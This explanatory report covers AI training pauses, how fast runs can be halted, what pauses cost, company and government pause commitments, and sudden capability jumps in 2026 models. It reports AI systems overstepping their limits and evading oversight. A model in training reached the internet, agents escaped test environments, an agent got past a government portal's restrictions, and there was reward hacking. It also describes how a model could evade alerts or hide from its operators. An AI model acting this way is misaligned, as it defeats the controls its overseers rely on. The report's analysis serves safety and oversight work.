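Training runs stop routinely because hardware fails so often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a pretraining run on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times during a 54-day period. Meta planned 47 of those stops. The other 419, mostly caused by faulty hardware, came about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed substantial manual work. The run still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 similar chips would stop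 about every half hour.

So that the run can restart smoothly, the software saves the weights, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set its next adjustment, and the run's position in the data. Halting RL also cuts off the attempts in progress. The model may have to start them again, which wastes some work but does no lasting damage.

If a paused training run resumes from the same checkpoint with the same data and scoring, the finished model will be practically the same as it would have been without the pause. Any benefit therefore comes from what people do during the pause. A pause gives testers more time, but this helps alignment only if they can use it.

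Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, good and bad. The model will probably learn the same things again unless the developer changes something, such as by fixing a flaw in the scoring that rewards cheating. The developer also has to go back far enough. In Anthropic's reward hacking study, misalignment rose sharply at a known point in RL, so a developer could have identified the checkpoints from before the rise. But if the model learned a harmful tendency during pretraining, every RL checkpoint will have it.

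Returning to an earlier checkpoint is less likely to remove a dangerous ability than a bad habit, because the ability often comes from skills the developer wants. If a company returns to a checkpoint from before its model could break into networks and then resumes teaching it to program, the hacking ability will probably come back, but the company will have gained time to prepare for it.

Abandoning the model is the most thorough option, but it doesn't always mean starting from nothing. If the trouble arose during RL, the developer can start a new run from the same base model. The abandoned weights can still be stolen until the developer deletes them.

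### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's first halt followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. That term comes from the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the lower "High" level, OpenAI promises not to deploy it without sufficient safeguards. At the Critical level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

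On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. During the pause, work on customer products continued, as did smaller training runs and tests, which researchers used to study the models' behavior and check the safeguards. The largest planned RL run remained on hold until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

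The second pause began with an incident on Sunday 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the model first gained access, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

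OpenAI then halted all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and finished further tests in which people or models attack the system. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that got online. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company planned a fresh run with additional alignment improvements.

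The August pause probably did more for alignment testing than the broader September one. In August, researchers could still train small models and watch what they did. The September pause stopped evaluations as well as training, so staff had time to repair the security gap but little chance to test the affected models. If a round of alignment testing and retraining takes ten days, as in the earlier example, two weeks allows one full round, and only if the models are available to test.

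On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a different default, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A run would stop if the evidence for its safety was missing, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong. OpenAI was still working on the framework and described a full safety case as a goal.

The company has also delayed releases instead of stopping runs, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such a delay protects the public but does less to reduce risks inside the company, because the finished model already exists there.

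### How quickly a run can stop

The time it takes to stop a run includes the time a person or an automated system needs to notice the problem, decide to intervene and halt the chips. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the alert can take up to 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work, by which point an hour could have passed.

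In September, the system detected the problem faster than those rules required, but stopping the run took about five times the 30 minutes allowed for a critical alert. The run ended about two hours and 42 minutes after the model first reached the internet. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy of a model can write nearly a million tokens in that time.

By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop or pause its job. In that time, the same copy would write about 3,500 tokens. The models' output also stops if the system itself fails. This is sensible because the company then loses computing time instead of having a model running that nobody can stop.

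The improvement is real, but the 35 seconds and the two and a half hours cover different periods. The September delay of two and a half hours included the failed automatic stop and whatever time staff needed to decide what to do, while the 35 seconds begin only after that decision. EconoTimes reports that the system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. If this automatic pause had worked in September, and detection had still taken 12 minutes, the run would have ended in about 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem.

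Fast halting also depends on the model doing something that sets off an alert. A model that becomes much better at hacking during RL, but only practises on its assigned tasks, would not set one off. The developer would learn of the new ability from capability tests. If those run weekly, detection takes three and a half days on average, so halting a few minutes faster would make almost no difference.

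### What stopping costs

The direct cost of idle chips is easy to calculate:

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × 24 × days

Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 12 days would cost $72 million at $2.50 per chip per hour. OpenAI's September pause lasted 12 days, counting the first and last days, but the chip count and hourly price are only illustrative. Cloud companies were renting out Nvidia's H100 chips for around $2.50 an hour in 2025, and newer chips cost more. With 300,000 chips at $5 an hour, the same pause would cost $432 million.

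At the original figures, the cluster costs $6 million a day, which allows a rough comparison of the four ways to stop:

| Act | Example | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and restart | 30 minutes without useful work | $125,000 |
| Pause | 12 days idle | $72 million |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | 7 days of training to repeat | $42 million |
| Abandon the model | 60 days of training discarded | $360 million |

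A brief halt costs so little that a company can stop first and investigate afterwards, provided false alarms are rare. Ten false alarms a day, each stopping the whole cluster for an hour, would waste about 40% of its time. Abandoning a model is much more expensive, and the cost rises with each day of training, from $60 million on day 10 of this run to $540 million on day 90. Managers will therefore be most reluctant to abandon a model near the end of its training, when it is also likely to be most capable.

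A pause costs less if the chips are put to other uses, such as serving customers, running smaller experiments or testing the checkpoint that caused the concern. If that work is worth three quarters as much as the paused run, the 12-day pause costs $18 million instead of $72 million. A partial pause like the one in August allows more of this work than a halt to all training and testing of the best models. Switching the chips off for the 12 days saves only about $3 million, if each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

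Lost lead time adds to the cost. In 2025, a leading model typically spent seven weeks at the top of Epoch's index. A company that finishes 12 days late loses about a quarter of that time if rivals don't change their plans. If being ahead earns it an extra $10 million a day, the delay costs $120 million in revenue, well above the cost of the idle chips.

At the index's trend of 14 points a year, a 12-day pause amounts to roughly half a point of capability. A six-month pause would amount to seven points, more than the five that separated Claude Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6. A company can recover fairly easily from the shorter delay, but the longer one could leave it a full model behind.

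A pause can also benefit the company. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without the August pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a total, and the published figures cover only part of its spending. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring could cost more than the pauses. If 70,000 of the 100,000 chips in an RL run generate the model's attempts, then at OpenAI's estimate of 20% extra inference compute, monitoring those attempts would take the equivalent of 14,000 more chips. That would cost $84 million over 100 days, more than leaving the whole cluster idle for 12 days.

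### Promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

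Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, partly because it had become hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It backed a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

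Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. RAND considered its highest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible", and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it met such a standard might have to pause for years.

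Anthropic's broadest reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, but it has made conditional commitments to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

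One of the thresholds in the policy is a test for a sudden gain. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI progress became twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if automated research was a plausible cause. It would measure that earlier rate over at least three generations of models. The company's own plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, detailed records of its AI development, and a published report that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with its models.

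Chris Painter of METR told TIME in February that he welcomed the new reports but worried about losing the fixed thresholds. Without a threshold to act as a tripwire, he said, the danger might grow slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic would presumably reply that the tripwires had already proved too vague to work. But the company says that in unclear cases it assumed the threshold had been crossed and applied the safeguards anyway. So the vagueness had weakened Anthropic's case to governments and competitors more than it had stopped the company from keeping its own promise.

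Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for another to go first, if each promises to hold back only when it is confident that the others are doing so. These promises can still help if companies can verify what their rivals are doing, because each then knows it won't be the only one to stop.

Anthropic's argument about competition is convincing mainly for long pauses. A company that stops for a year may well fall too far behind to compete, but one that stops for two weeks loses about half a point on the index. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause just long enough for a round or two of alignment tests, and it could probably have tolerated the delay.

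OpenAI's August pause is some evidence for this, because the company stopped part of its work without waiting for others. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up its own unconditional promise. A few days before the pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require one if developers followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report. Axios noted the reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two. Both companies' models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

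It is unclear how much OpenAI's written policy contributed to the pause. According to Forlini, the *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI had also just suffered a highly public break-in, which might have been enough to prompt the pause on its own. The framework leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject the recommendations of the company's safety group. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause.

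Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She thought companies should aim to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay by a fixed amount. Freedman thought the length of future pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard companies find it to verify alignment internally.

By the end of November, OpenAI was making much the same argument about competition as Anthropic had made in February. It said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for rules that would apply to several companies at once, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic had called for a global pause. Rivals that agree to hold back a product can be accused of collusion.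 TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### Legal powers to halt a run

Governments could make a pause apply to everyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI. According to Stan, it requires the state to work towards a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and test it regularly.

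Stan also reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. This objection is strongest for released models, especially those with open weights. A model still in training normally runs only on computers its developer controls, so the developer can halt it unless someone has stolen a copy.

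A government order would also be too slow for an emergency like the one in September. That run ended in under three hours, and OpenAI published its report five days later. In a separate case in June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Officials can't stop something they don't know about, so these powers would need to come with a duty to report incidents quickly.

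Legal powers would be more useful for decisions that take days or weeks, such as whether a paused run may resume. Currently the company decides this, and outsiders may learn of the decision late. The September pause ended on 1 October, but the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) appeared on 24 October.

In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, the company's agents had escaped from testing environments. The state is seeking a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI could not rewrite such an order when it became inconvenient, as it could a voluntary policy.

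## Large gaps between successive models

The capability gap between a model and its successor can be unusually large because of a big increase in compute, a new training method, or AI that speeds up the research behind the next model.

### What opens a gap

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each numbered GPT model as for the one before, according to Epoch AI. Compute for the industry's largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, so OpenAI's training compute grew at about the normal rate. The step was large mostly because the company waited so long between numbered models.

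To jump well ahead of the trend, a company would need to already have chips that it isn't using for training, because it couldn't buy enough new ones quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate hundredfold growth takes five years. Companies may have such chips, since Epoch noted in September 2025 that most leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while companies kept building data centres. A company in that position can suddenly put a much larger share of its chips into one training run.

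A new training method can improve models much faster than growth in training compute can. The methods behind reasoning models, for example, cut the pretraining compute needed to reach the same capability by a factor of ten. Training compute that grows fivefold a year takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, but a company can apply a new method to its next model as soon as the method works.

AI speeds up the search for such methods when it helps with research. If each model helps to build the next, the gaps could keep growing. To find out whether this has started, researchers need a measure that can compare models several generations apart.

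### How an index merges many tests

No single test can do this. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore puts many tests on one scale with a statistical method called item response theory. In its usual form, the method gives every model an ability *A* and every test a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and assumes that

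expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

where *s* describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Software then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. Not every model has to take every test, because models that share some tests link the rest.

Anthropic bases its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few of those tests appear in both the internal and the public data, so a score of 160 on Anthropic's version doesn't mean the same as 160 on Epoch's.

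The method is less precise for models that score near the top of its tests, as new frontier models do. With *s* = 1, a rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to 0.12 units of ability, while a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to 0.95, about eight times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore considerably shift the estimate for a very strong model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and described it as a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description, while Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In an outside test of research skill, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five unpublished insights about machine learning, up from two for Opus 4.6.

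To see whether the jump was above trend, Anthropic plotted the index scores of its models over time, keeping only those that set a new company record. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, and then calculated

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means no change of pace. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes for two of them:

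| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The results differ so much because the second line has very few points. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it depends almost entirely on the step from that model to Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates the two scores from Anthropic's graph at about 153 and 161. At the old pace, a gain of eight points would have taken about six months instead of two, a ratio of about 3. The article suggests that this ratio may be lower than 4.28 because the scores were read inexactly from the graph.

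The ratio depends as much on the release date as on the score. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been about 1.5.

The error bars are also wide. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests, and the score for Mythos Preview varied a lot because few of the tests were hard enough for it. If the true score were within three points of 161, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.2. Anthropic worried most about the choice of tests, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. When the company varied the data and the method, the upward bend remained but its size changed significantly. Progress at Anthropic probably sped up, but in April nobody could say with much confidence by how much.

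Anthropic also had to decide whether AI had caused the speed-up, because its safety policy covers AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who built the model. They traced the gains they could identify to specific advances by human researchers, who had received little help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic told some outside reviewers more but kept the details secret to protect its research, so everyone else has to take this account largely on trust.

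The company also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this makes overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because researchers still need scarce computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about a fortyfold gain in productivity. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power *x* of productivity, then 40ˣ = 2, so *x* is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

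Anthropic's last argument was that Mythos Preview couldn't have sped up its own development. That is true, but earlier models could have sped it up, and the interviews are the only evidence that they didn't. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

### Above-trend models in autumn 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch's index, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. Bogaart and colleagues report that the score was above the trend for reasoning models, but note that it is only one data point.

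*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also found that the gain was uneven. Compared with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, the model improved minimally on some tests and a lot on others. Opus 5.5 still scored slightly higher on a few tests in which a judge rates a finished piece of work. An average gain of a few points can therefore include a very large gain on one kind of task, which matters if that task is dangerous.

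Other developers have explained above-trend scores differently. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's score to more compute and organisational investment. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks or people inside the company judge it differently. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, because more compute, better methods and AI assistance would all raise it.

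### The UK's hardest cyber test

A moderate gain in general ability can turn consistent failure on one task into consistent success. The UK government's AI Security Institute published an example in December 2026. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

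The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both newer models solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, after an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

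The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. No defenders opposed the attack, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result still surprised the institute, which had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

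The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small number of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its 12 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are compatible with a rate as low as 78%. Even an increase from 22% to 78% would be large.

Tests that award success on separate tasks showed a much smaller change. The AI security company Irregular also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

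| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

Improvements of this size can take a model from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it, especially if the model can recover from mistakes. For example, suppose a task has 20 stages and the model gets three independent tries at each. If each try works half the time, the model gets through a stage 87.5% of the time and through all 20 only 7% of the time. If each try works 83% of the time, it gets through a stage 99.5% of the time and completes the task 91% of the time. The success rate per try has less than doubled, but a tester who runs each model a dozen times might well see no successes with the older model and few or no failures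 with the newer one.

This gap is between the models the institute tested. It had not yet reported on other developers' models when it published the result, and one of those might have succeeded in some runs. Anthropic's lead in this field had been short in the spring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the small company network. The institute thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, so a developer can pull ahead in hacking without training a model for it.

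Models' hacking ability was also improving much faster than the institute had thought. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had put the doubling time at 4.7 months, measured at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the institute's projections as well. Part of any surprise in this field may therefore come from forecasts that were too slow, rather than from a jump between two particular models.

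### Whether someone will build a slightly worse version first

People who think about the future of AI have long disagreed about whether much larger gaps are likely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that they are unlikely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the economy and military power almost as much. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

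Paul Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling currently takes about 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, since chimpanzees have similar brains but nothing like human technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could increase suddenly as a side effect. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more steadily.

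In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, accepts that every powerful system will have a precursor, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of material that almost could. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but one that can hide everything may misbehave. In that case, a small rise in ability would produce a large change in behaviour, and tests on the weaker system would have looked reassuring.

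Yudkowsky also thinks that Christiano dismisses the example of human evolution too easily. He argues that natural selection needed only a modest number of genetic changes to turn an ape's brain into one that could master nuclear physics, so some small changes in design must bring very broad gains, and AI developers might find one. He adds that AI can work on its own successors inside a company before it has much effect on the outside world.

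The events of 2026 fit parts of both arguments. Mythos Preview soon had close rivals, as Christiano would expect. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra by most measures, never succeeded on the UK range. Christiano's argument, like the averaging argument about pretraining, is convincing about general ability but gives much less reason to rule out a sudden jump on one dangerous task.

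Historical evidence also suggests that very large jumps are uncommon. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Twelve trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower. They found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, counted 12 big discontinuities and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard.

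*Foom and doom 1*, which is sympathetic to Yudkowsky's side, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. But it gives some examples of simple inventions that came late, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

Thresholds explain several of the jumps that AI Impacts found. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. In 1919, one crossed it without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted it, since a missile has to travel extremely fast to fly that far. Similarly, a developer that tracks scores like Irregular's may get some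 warning before a model can complete a whole attack.

These historical counts are less reassuring about AI than they appear, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of normal progress. On the figures above, Mythos Preview arrived about four months early. Even a moderate jump would have required it to arrive ten years early, which at 15.7 points a year means a gain of 157 points in one release. GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 are only 48 points apart on Epoch's index. A jump equal to one year of normal progress wouldn't appear in AI Impacts' list, but it could easily make a developer's alignment tests out of date.

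### How far automated research could shorten the time between generations

In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview might be the start of a lasting acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. In the autumn, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to investigate. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

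According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic got almost the same ratio, 1.86, in April with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5. The faster pace has therefore lasted, while the ratio of 4.3 probably depended heavily on one model and its release date.

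METR also calculated a ratio of 1.4 for all developers together. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices made in the analysis.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are both right, AI now adds about 70% to the old rate of progress. Anthropic's figures from April implied about 30%, so either AI's contribution grew quickly or the earlier estimate was too low. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)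 states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the measured tasks are also well specified. Progress on vaguer work may be slower. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

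Much larger accelerations are possible in theory. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The table shows Epoch's trend of 14 points a year at several speeds. For comparison, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points.

| Speed of progress | Months needed for 24 points | Points gained in three months |
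|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 21 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 15 | 5 |
| 1.9 times | 11 | 7 |
| 3 times | 7 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 2 | 35 |

Research would probably speed up as AI improves. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes early AI speeding up research slightly and later AI, which does most of the work itself, speeding it up many times. If a generation takes 24 months of research at human speed and each new model doubles the pace, the next three generations take 12, six and three months.

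Limited computing power could slow this down, as Anthropic assumes in its estimates. Training time also limits how often models can be released. If a run lasts 100 days and a company trains one flagship at a time, it can't release successors more often than about every three months. Once releases reach that limit, faster research would increase the capability gap between successive models instead of bringing releases closer together. At ten times the current speed, the gap between one model and the next would exceed the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

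Alignment testing would have to keep up with faster progress. The frontier now advances by about 0.4 points on Epoch's index during a ten-day round of testing and retraining, and would advance by almost four if progress were ten times as fast. Testers could use the same AI to work faster, but they would then depend on models whose alignment they had had little time to check.

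## Whether frequent releases prevent large jumps

A developer can try to keep the gaps between models small by releasing them often. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and treats it as a central part of its safety strategy. It hopes that the company, its users and the rest of society can get used to one modest improvement at a time, and find and deal with any problems before the next model arrives.

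### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page from early 2025, says that the company used to expect a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who expects such a moment can only practise for it, by treating today's systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that in such a series, people make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

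OpenAI doesn't list its premises, but the argument depends on at least four:

- each new model is only a little more capable than the one before;
- the best released model is close to the best model that exists;
- the developer tests each model, and fixes what it finds, before the next one arrives;
- what people learn from one model still applies to the next.

The page drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the page favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

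Another objection is that the "continuous" progress OpenAI now expects could be predictable without being manageable. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that forecasters call progress continuous when new results fit the earlier trend. Such progress can still be extremely fast. OpenAI's own page predicts that the transformation will start within a few years, and that the world after advanced AI will probably differ more from today's world than today's world does from that of the 1500s.

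### How large each step is

Released models have mostly improved in small steps. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100 days. Over those 17 changes, the top score rose from about 126 to 161, an average of about two points per change.

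Two points is less than the uncertainty in a single score. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June, scores 161.3 with a confidence interval from 158.4 to 170.3. Epoch counts any higher estimate as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The 17 leaders came from several companies, so they don't show what the customers of one company experienced. Epoch's data on OpenAI's main models gives a better idea:

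| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
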